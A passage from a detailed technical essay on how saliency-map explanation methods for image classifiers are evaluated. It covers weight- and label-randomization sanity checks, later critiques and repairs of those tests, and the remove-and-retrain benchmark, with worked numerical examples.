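They computed this correlation twice, once with signed values and once with absolute values. Pixels that count strongly for the class and pixels that count strongly against it are at opposite ends of the signed ranking, but both are near the top of the absolute ranking. Maps are commonly displayed using absolute values, so that a bright pixel means "important" whatever its sign.

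For ImageNet they added two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small matching windows of two pictures for brightness, contrast and pattern. The other correlates histograms of gradients, which roughly describe a picture's edges by recording the directions in which brightness changes within each cell of 16 by 16 pixels. (These are not gradients of the network's output.) They used neither measure for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, whose images look less natural.

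To find out what counts as a low score, they compared real maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with images of random noise. For the gradient, input×gradient and integrated gradients, the average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures. A clearly higher score therefore means that two maps have something in common, but not necessarily anything about the network. Two maps that both contain the outline of the same bird will also score well above zero.

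### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Their maps changed drastically as soon as the top layer's weights were randomized and stayed different as lower layers were randomized too.

Grad-CAM's result was less clear when measured by SSIM. On Inception v3, its scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. This is probably because its maps are blurry. The SSIM windows were only 5 pixels wide, so most of them would be nearly uniform in both maps. The visual change is better evidence, but the verdict on Grad-CAM then depends partly on the kind of judgement by eye that the paper warns against.

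The gradient had also done worse in an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the cascade on 200 test images for each data set. On Inception v3, the rank correlations for gradients and integrated gradients fell at first but then stayed steady even as the network was badly degraded, while input×gradient changed the most. They concluded that explanations from random and trained networks were generally similar. The October paper, which replaced this short one, is more discriminating. It reports signed and absolute scores separately, adds more similarity measures, and finds that the gradient passes the test.

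Guided backpropagation failed because randomizing the upper layers barely changed its maps, even though it destroyed the network's ability to classify. Adebayo and colleagues first wrote that random weights did not affect the maps at all, but later corrected this. The maps become distorted once the randomization reaches the lower layers, although the map from a completely random network still looks very much like the input image.

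This correction narrows the finding without overturning it. Nie and colleagues' analysis predicts the same pattern, since only the filters in the lower layers shape the map. Guided backpropagation ignores the part of the network that turns features into a decision, so its maps can't explain that decision.

In a medical example in the appendix, Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages in months from bone X-rays and randomized all its weights. They described the guided backpropagation maps from before and after as virtually indistinguishable. This claim needs some caution because the correction concerned the same method and also involved fully random networks. But even a partial resemblance would be troubling, since a radiologist who saw only the map from the randomized network would have no reason to suspect that the network had learned nothing.

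Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, unsurprisingly failed too. However, one referee noticed that in the version Adebayo and colleagues submitted to NIPS, the guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them. In one picture, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner a weight of zero, so the product should have been zero there too, but it wasn't. If the referee was right, the submission had tested guided backpropagation twice under different names. Guided Grad-CAM's failure is therefore weaker evidence than guided backpropagation's failure, which Nie and colleagues had also derived mathematically.

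### When the input shows through

Integrated gradients and input×gradient were harder to classify. As the weights became random, the maps still looked like the input image, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation stayed high when computed on absolute values, but when the signs were kept, the curves for both methods on Inception v3 coincided with the curve for the plain gradient, which had passed.

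For example, take a linear model with eight inputs, x = (0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 8, 2, 1). The first four are blank background, like most of an MNIST image, and the other four are part of a pen stroke. Suppose we replace the trained weights (3, −2, 1, 4, 2, −3, 1, −1) with random ones (−1, 2, −3, 1, −2, 2, 3, 1). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would again match input×gradient.

| Method | Trained weights | Random weights | Rank correlation, absolute values | Rank correlation with signs |
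|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −2, 1, 4, 2, −3, 1, −1) | (−1, 2, −3, 1, −2, 2, 3, 1) | −0.56 | −0.47 |
| Input×gradient | (0, 0, 0, 0, 18, −24, 2, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −18, 16, 6, 1) | 0.97 | −0.59 |

The weights have little in common, and neither do the gradient's scores. But the absolute scores of input×gradient stay in nearly the same order. The blank pixels remain at zero, the two brightest pixels swap the top two places, and the other two stroke pixels keep their ranks. A map of absolute values would therefore show the same stroke in both cases. A map with positive scores in red and negative scores in blue would look quite different, because three of the four stroke pixels have changed sign.

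The negative correlations are due to chance in this example. Over many random draws, the signed correlations and the gradient's absolute correlation would average near zero. Most of the similarity behind the 0.97 comes from the blank pixels, which are blank because of the image. With half the pixels blank, the absolute rank correlation for input×gradient can't fall below 27/37, or about 0.73, whatever the non-zero weights are. It would average about 0.86 if the weights put the four stroke pixels in a random order each time.

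Adebayo and colleagues checked this effect on ImageNet photographs without any network. They held a photograph x fixed, drew two random vectors u and v to stand in for gradients, and compared x ⊙ u with x ⊙ v. The products remained similar even when u and v differed drastically. A method that multiplies a noisy gradient by the input could therefore return mostly the input.

One referee attributed the effect to these methods' special treatment of the value zero, which makes some sense for MNIST, where zero is the blank background, but not for photographs. On this view, the randomization test exposed the same baseline problem that Kindermans and colleagues had already found by recoding the inputs.

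Whether integrated gradients failed therefore depends on how someone reads the map. The map changes with the network if the signs are visible and the user pays attention to them, but if the display shows only brightness, much of what the user sees would be there for any network. Kim (2021), a co-author of the paper, left out this distinction in the lecture slides *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*. One slide showed maps from guided backpropagation and integrated gradients before and after the weights were randomized, along with the question of whether explanations change when the prediction changes and the answer "No!"

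### Training on shuffled labels

The data randomization test replaces the random network with a trained one that could not have learned anything useful about the classes. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a network on them. Large networks can memorise such labels one image at a time, and this one was trained until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Its accuracy on new images stayed at the level of guessing. The researchers then computed maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels.

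They ran this test with both small networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, but not on ImageNet. The results broadly matched those of the first test:

- Maps from the plain gradient and from SmoothGrad changed substantially.
- Grad-CAM's maps broke up into disconnected patches.
- Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still highlighted plausible parts of the image. For a handwritten 0, the network trained on shuffled labels still got positive scores across most of the digit.
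- In the maps from integrated gradients and input×gradient, many signs changed but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

If researchers assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations had never described how a scan related to its diagnosis. The concern was practical because at least one group had already used guided backpropagation in a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound images.

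Kim argued that a map showing features the network might have used is not enough if it doesn't show how the network used them. Kim's example was a set of images of a kidney, a lung, a pancreas and a colon, in which the explanation always highlights a dotty texture. In one case the network labels all four images as cancer, and in another only two. Since the explanation is the same in both cases, a doctor can't tell from it whether the dots count towards cancer at all.

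One of the referees for Adebayo and colleagues identified a weakness in this test, though. To memorise an image, a network must pick out something distinctive about it, and the same features may also help classify the image correctly. The shape of a handwritten 0 could serve both purposes. Some similarity between the two maps might therefore be correct. The referee still expected to see a difference, and after a reply from Adebayo and colleagues raised the paper's rating to 8, but still asked for a fuller discussion of the test. The weight test does not have this problem, because a network with random weights has not memorised anything.

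### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues explained their results by analogy with an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks places where brightness changes sharply. It uses no training data or neural network, so its output depends only on the image. They found that this output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps of the same photographs.

The edge picture can also look like an explanation. In a photograph of a bird, the strongest edges often run along the bird, so someone who knows that the network classified it as a junco will see the beak and wings outlined and conclude that the network relied on them. Adebayo and colleagues called this confirmation bias. They also kept only the edges of an image, set everything else to zero and computed new maps. For guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, these maps looked similar to the originals.

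To see where the edges come from, they analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter w. It slides the filter across a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

S(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is active and 0 if it is not. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

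The image affects this formula only by determining which units around each pixel are active. In a uniform region, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active units can change, and the gradient changes with it.

A one-dimensional version makes this concrete. Let the unit at pixel i compute −2xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ + 2xᵢ₋₁ and apply a ReLU, and let the image be a long row of 1s followed by a long row of 5s. In each flat stretch the sum equals the pixel value, so the units are active. At the last 1, the sum is −10 + 1 + 2 = −7, and at the first 5 it is −10 + 5 + 2 = −3, so these two units are inactive. Around the boundary, the gradients are as follows:

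| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with every filter weight's sign reversed | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both filters produce a map that is flat except near the edge, and neither is trained. The two flat stretches also have the same gradient, although one is five times as bright as the other.

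The effect requires the filter to have both positive and negative weights. A blurring filter with only positive weights would keep every unit active on an image of positive values, so the gradient would be constant and the map would show no edges. This exception matters little because random filters nearly always have mixed signs. A bigger limitation is that the formula covers only one layer. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only that a similar principle perhaps holds for stacked layers. Their own results count against a simple extension to deep networks, since the plain gradient of Inception v3 changed drastically under randomization instead of consistently showing the same edges.

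The referees found the tests more convincing than the edge argument. One called the analysis of the convolutional layer hand-wavy and noted that some of the maps highlighted parts of the bird that contained no edges. Another argued that a one-layer convolutional network really is a kind of edge detector followed by pooling, so a correct explanation of it should show edges. This second objection seems right, and it also applies to trained networks. They do use edges, so a map full of edges might be faithful. A map's resemblance to the output of an edge detector is a reason for suspicion, but only the randomization tests can show that the edges would appear whatever the network had learned.

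### How far the authors took their results

Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a way to determine what a method can and can't be used for. They hoped the tests would guide the design of new methods, and wrote that the paper was not meant as "a verdict on existing methods". One referee had asked them to recommend methods, but the paper's conclusion doesn't recommend any.

Adebayo and colleagues also allowed that a map could fail both tests and still contain some information, because a network's architecture shapes how it processes an image even when its weights are random. Their shorter paper cites an experiment in which a simple classifier, trained on the features of a random convolutional network, misread only 2% of MNIST digits. The paper suggests that saliency maps mostly reflect the lower layers, where the architecture influences features most strongly. A map that barely changes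 after randomization could therefore reveal something about the architecture, but few people look at saliency maps for that purpose.

The criticism came from people close to the methods, which makes it hard to dismiss as an attack by outsiders. According to the conference slides of Adebayo and colleagues, five of the six authors worked at Google Brain, one of them also at Berkeley, and Adebayo, who was at MIT, did the work during a residency at Google. Kim had also co-authored SmoothGrad. When Kim later showed an audience six saliency maps of one bird, each from a different popular method, two were labeled "My work from 2018".

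Other researchers soon adopted the tests as a routine check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both to networks that locate and name objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the cascade to check a new image classifier designed to be interpretable, and found that its maps changed considerably once the weights were random. The paper took the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't establish this, because a changed map shows only that the map depends on the weights. Researchers also disputed how conclusive a failure is, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data's distribution.

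## The dispute over what the randomization tests prove, 2018–2024

A saliency map can stay the same under randomization even if the method depends on the weights. The similarity measure may miss the change, the trained and random networks may respond to the same object, or the randomization may leave much of the network's computation intact. Critics raised these objections from 2018 onwards, considerably weakening the case against integrated gradients. The case against guided backpropagation and similar methods remained stronger, because a mathematical argument published in the meantime explained why the upper layers have so little effect on their maps.

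### Absolute values and black pixels

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to the short workshop version of the tests before the full paper appeared. They had helped invent integrated gradients, and they defended only that method, using only MNIST digits.

The workshop paper had found rank correlations of nearly 1 between the integrated gradients maps of trained and randomized networks. Sundararajan and Taly showed that almost any two networks would have produced this result. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline they all score zero and tie for last place in both maps of absolute values. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are in unrelated orders, the expected rank correlation for a large image is about

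3p / (1 + p + p²)

With 80% of the pixels black, the correlation is 0.98. It would still be about 0.97 even if the two networks ranked the pen-stroke pixels in exactly opposite orders.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascade with 50 images of digits. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, it dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random and then levelled off at about 0.4. Digits multiplied by unrelated random vectors had an average correlation of 0.424, so the maps from the trained and random networks had little in common beyond the image by which both were multiplied.

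The usual display hid the difference too. When positive and negative scores were shown separately, parts of a handwritten 8 changed sign as the weights became random. The trained network's map marked whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. Rescaling each map to the full range of brightness also hid the fact that the random networks' scores summed to almost zero, so there was hardly any output left to explain.

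Adebayo and colleagues later added a note to the workshop paper saying that the October version addresses these concerns. The best reply to the objection is that users look at pictures, which often show only absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that displays needed more work. They said they had not shown that attributions are trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown them to be untrustworthy. For integrated gradients, then, the failure comes mostly from the display, and showing the signs largely fixes it.

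### Why some methods ignore the upper layers

Many methods that alter the backward pass fail the randomization test even when their maps keep the signs of the attributions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf tested a range of these methods by randomizing networks layer by layer, starting from the last. Many still produced nearly the same map when the last layers, and even some convolutional layers, were random. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues later corrected their claim about those maps.

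Their explanation starts with how these methods work. Many of them pass a score down through the network by multiplying it by one matrix per layer:

map = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ v

Here v is a vector that selects the class, Zₙ is the matrix for the last layer and Z₁ is the matrix for the first. One common version of LRP, α1β0, divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones, so its matrices contain no negative numbers.

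Consider a network with two units in every layer and, for simplicity, the same matrix Z each time, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The starting vector is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Z² has rows (0.61, 0.52) and (0.39, 0.48), and its two columns, which are the maps for the two classes, are already close together. Further layers bring them closer still:

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
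|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.838 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.984 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.999 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.9999 |

This happens because each new column is a mixture of the old columns with no negative coefficients, so it has to lie between them. Under mild conditions, all the columns end up pointing in one direction, c. The product is then a rank-one matrix, which has the form cγᵀ for some vector γ, and applying it to the starting vector gives

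cγᵀv = (γ·v) c

The choice of class affects only the number γ·v, which scales the whole map and is removed when the map is rescaled for display. Randomizing an upper layer has just as little effect, because that layer only changes the vector that enters the product below it. At most, the number changes sign, as it did for PatternAttribution when the last layer was random, and this swaps the map's positive and negative regions.

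Negative entries can prevent this convergence. A matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns every vector by 45 degrees, so two maps that start at right angles stay at right angles through any number of such layers. The ordinary gradient is also a product of matrices with mixed signs, and it does not converge. But a few negative entries may not be enough. The LRP variant α2β1 has them and still converged in the experiments, and the larger settings that avoided convergence gave rather noisy maps.

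Sixt, Granz and Landgraf measured the effect on 200 images by starting the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and comparing the results near the input. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly every modified method brought the vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. For α1β0, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even on a network with only six layers. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The converging methods gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

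DeepLIFT, the one exception, keeps separate positive and negative scores but lets them mix as it passes them back through the network. For example, a negative score that passes through a negative weight adds to the positive total. When Sixt, Granz and Landgraf removed this mixing, DeepLIFT split into two separate chains and converged like the rest. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they changed only one thing and DeepLIFT failed as predicted.

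The proof does not cover every method that failed. Guided backpropagation's backward pass is not a plain product of matrices, so Sixt, Granz and Landgraf relied on an earlier analysis by Nie and colleagues for that method. For PatternAttribution, they had only measurements on one set of matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the existing theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new, and proposes that these maps show the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input. If so, the maps could still be informative, though not about the choice between classes.

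### Images with a single object

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld attributed the test failures to the data instead in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains one digit and nothing else. If a random network represents the image reasonably well, its map may highlight the digit, and so may a correct map of the trained network. The two maps would then match regardless of how good the saliency method was. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single centred object that the correct label names.

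They described this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Their remedy is to consider several tasks t that the image x could have come from, and to average the difference between the maps over them:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(x, θₜ) − E(x, θ′)] × P(t | x)

Here θₜ stands for the weights after training on task t, and θ′ for random weights. The original test is the case that uses only the standard task.

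Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which they knew what a correct map should highlight:

- They deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave this network a map clearly different from a random network's.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object that it needed.
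- They paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso with a baboon, so that only the first picture determined the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps covered only the espresso, while those of a random network, and of the same network before fine-tuning, covered both pictures.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on the tasks with several objects, and Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these results to prefer either.

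This shows that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on training, but not that they depend on the layers that choose between classes. A network that has learned to ignore baboons may do so in its convolutional layers, which guided backpropagation is already known to reflect. Randomizing the espresso network from the top down would be a better test, because it would leave the convolutional layers trained and scramble only the final decision.

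The objection is stronger against using a single standard data set. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports that Narine Kokhlikyan and co-authors had also found in 2021 that the same method could perform very differently when the model and task changed. Yona and Greenfeld still accepted that a map for debugging a model must depend on the model, but they worried that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since even guided backpropagation can meet it.

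### What survives randomization from the top

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two tests. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse on the randomization test than the gradient, input×gradient and integrated gradients. The researchers then blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and LRP did substantially better than the other three. Most of the researchers had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their two main arguments can be checked independently.

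The first argument is that SSIM rewards noise. For two maps A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result.

Noise can hide a complete failure. Suppose a map consists of a fixed pattern that does not depend on the weights, plus noise that has nine times the pattern's variance and changes whenever the weights do. If the pattern's variance is 1, two such maps have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 10 each, so the factor is about 2/20, or 0.1. The method would seem to respond strongly to the weights, although its only meaningful content never changed. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so noise may explain part of the plain gradient's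 good score.

The second argument is that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a stretch of grass, the layers above them cannot respond to it, and the grass should score near zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, and the LRP maps kept much of their structure across five sets of random weights. For instance, the surface of a lake still scored low, and the outline of a fish remained visible.

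Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Imagine a unit with random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, whose inputs fall into a strong group and a weak group. Every strong activation is at least K times as large as every weak one. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most

1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(number of weak activations / number of strong ones)

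With groups of equal size and K = 5, this is about 6%. It rises to 35% if weak activations outnumber strong ones by a hundred to one, so the argument is weaker when strong activations are rare. The proof also covers only a single unit, and the only evidence that it extends to a whole network comes from the pictures.

Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer and add them back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals because much of the signal had bypassed the random weights. A faithful map of this network should therefore hardly change, and a large change would be misleading.

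These arguments are strong reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they are less informative about guided backpropagation in particular. Blurring the main object in a photograph should worsen almost any classifier's predictions, so a map that always marks the foreground can do well on the occlusion test without reflecting the choice of class. *When Explanations Lie* also compared maps for two classes from the same trained network, without randomizing anything, so surviving activations can't explain why the converging methods gave almost identical maps while others did not.

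Binder and colleagues did not reject the test's basic premise, but they wanted researchers to use the similarity score only as a binary check on whether randomization affects the map at all. They also pointed out that nobody would deploy a randomized network, though occlusion has a similar problem because it relies on unnatural images. In the first version of their paper, from 2022, they called the test "often overestimated", but they dropped that phrase from the published abstract.

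### Repairing the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two new versions of the weight test, meant to remove these faults. The paper built on their workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). Two of the researchers had also worked on Binder and colleagues' paper.

Smooth MPRT is a version of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT) meant to reduce noise. It averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and it randomizes the network from the bottom up. The averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse, because their maps changed less when the network was randomized, while the result for guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest difference between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. About nine tenths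 of the gap remained, which suggests that noise explains only a small part of it, unless the averaging left much of the noise in place.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. To do this, it sorts the pixel scores into bins and computes the entropy ξ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i:

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

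score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

For example, if a trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of three others, its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map spreads the pixels evenly over the four bins, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.47. A noisy map no longer has an automatic advantage, because its entropy is already high before the network is randomized.

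The ranking changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. No method was best across all the networks and data sets. Hedström and colleagues also included a random attribution, which should have come last every time. It ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings it still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, so the measure is not a sound basis for choosing among methods.

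Another weakness of Efficient MPRT is that it relies on entropy, which depends on how many pixels have each score but not on where they are. If randomization moved every bright pixel from the dog to the grass, the test score would be zero, as if nothing had changed.

Hedström and colleagues checked the reliability of all three versions by testing whether their scores and rankings stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. The repairs helped a little, since the original never came first in any of the 16 combinations of data, network and methods. But many of the differences were within the margin of error, and no version scored higher than 0.74, where a perfect score is 1.

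All the methods they tested changed to some degree under randomization, so all of them passed the binary check that Binder and colleagues had recommended. Passing is easy when layers are randomized from the bottom up or all at once, because this destroys the filters that shape nearly every map, including those produced by guided backpropagation. The original test randomized layers from the top down, so it could reveal whether a map depended on the layers that make the final decision. The repaired versions make the comparison fairer but largely lose that information.

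### Still in use as a pass mark

Researchers kept using the tests despite the criticism. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents passing them as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Papers on new methods often treat passing as a mark of quality. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) concludes that its method passes both the cascading and the layer-by-layer versions, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* praises the explanations of one object detector because they pass.

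*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) does the same for a method that explains how far apart a model places two inputs. In its example, comparing a bee with a fly, most of the rank correlations after randomization were low, and the paper takes this as evidence that the method depends strongly on the model. But randomizing the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. The test can't show whether that layer mattered little to the model or the method missed its contribution.

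Some newer work has adopted the repairs. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which compares explanations for satellite and aerial images, uses both Efficient MPRT and a comparison of maps for different classes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), which reviews ways to evaluate explanations, lists the weight test and its variants as a measure of fidelity. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still counted failed sanity checks among the common failures of attribution methods.

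### What a fail and a pass license

Whether a failed test matters depends on what the map is for. Someone who wants to know why a network preferred "cat" to "dog" needs a map that depends on the final layer. If the map stays much the same when that layer is randomized, they should reject it for this purpose, provided that the class scores changed and the comparison kept the signs of the map's values. Guided backpropagation's maps also barely change when the user selects another class in an intact network, so the case for rejecting them doesn't rest on the randomization test alone.

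Passing a test of the upper layers is necessary for some uses of a saliency map but not all. *When Explanations Lie* gives the example of brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease, where simple local features already predict the disease and no competing object appears in the image. A method that ignores the upper layers could still point to those features.

Passing a randomization test is never enough to show that a saliency method is sound, since even noise passes if it changes with the weights. One attempt to repair LRP passed without being sound. It used a non-converging rule in the fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16 but kept the old rule in the convolutional layers. Randomization then changed the maps, but mostly by making some regions brighter or darker. The class could affect how strongly a region stood out, but still not which details the map showed there.

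## Attributions tested by removal, by users and by proof, 2019–2024

A randomization test shows whether a map depends on the network's weights, but not whether the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction or whether the map helps users. To answer those questions, some researchers deleted the inputs that an attribution ranked highest, and others asked people to pick out faulty models. Language researchers had a similar debate about attention weights, and researchers later proved limits on what users can learn from integrated gradients and SHAP.

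### Removing pixels and retraining

The older check, which altered the highest-scoring pixels, was open to the objection that unnatural images could lower the class score by themselves. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this objection by training new networks on the altered images. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has three steps:

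- Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
- In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
- Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If an attribution method finds the pixels that carry the information, removing them should sharply reduce accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 networks on photographs from ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They trained five networks for each setting and compared 18 attribution methods with two controls that don't use the network: a random choice of pixels and an edge detector.

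Removing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images still reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unlike its training data, not from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show how removing features without retraining the model can mislead. They made data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, so a completely wrong ranking would have passed the older check. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 useless features were gone.

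The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

| How the pixels were chosen | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| At random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
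| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal on all three data sets. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of removal, but guided backpropagation slightly beat random removal on Birdsnap and Food 101 when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad did even worse. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered the network's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

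Two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than anything else. All three start from the gradients g₁ to gₙ at one pixel in n noisy copies of the image, with n = 15 in these experiments. If ḡ is their average, the scores are

SmoothGrad: ḡ

SmoothGrad-Squared: (1/n) Σₖ gₖ²

VarGrad: (1/n) Σₖ (gₖ − ḡ)²

Suppose the gradients at one pixel are 3, −3, 3 and −3, and those at another are 1, 1, 1 and 1. SmoothGrad gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0. The squared versions rank the first pixel higher because the output is sensitive to it in every noisy copy of the image, even though the gradient's sign changes. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, but they left the explanation to future work.

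The signs of the scores also explain part of the basic methods' poor results. The benchmark ranked pixels by their signed scores, so pixels with large negative gradients came last. After 90% of the pixels were removed, the remaining tenth had the most negative scores, and the network may well have been very sensitive to many of them. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. Saliency maps usually show absolute values, so "barely better than random" describes what users see more fairly than "worse than random", though it is still a poor result for methods that people use to find the pixels that matter.

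### The retrained network is a different network

The main objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the network the attribution was meant to explain. Suppose every image contains the same clue twice and the original network uses only the first copy. A faithful attribution ranks that copy highest. When that copy is removed, the retrained network learns to use the second, so accuracy stays the same and the faithful attribution scores poorly.

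Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, but replied that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been unimportant or redundant. Testing at several levels of removal should reveal redundancy, because accuracy would drop suddenly once every copy of the information was gone.

This works on artificial data with a few duplicated features. It is less reassuring for photographs, where a model can reach 63.53% accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels, so the clues must be duplicated across the image. A bad ROAR result has two possible causes, so it is less informative than a good one.

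Good results can also mislead, because the test seems to favour smooth maps. Two later papers ran it on the small images of CIFAR-10. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found Grad-CAM among the best methods and integrated gradients weak. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy didn't drop for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed, while Grad-CAM again did well. The 2021 paper suggested that Grad-CAM may have benefited from its smooth maps, and reported that smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved that method's result to about the same level.

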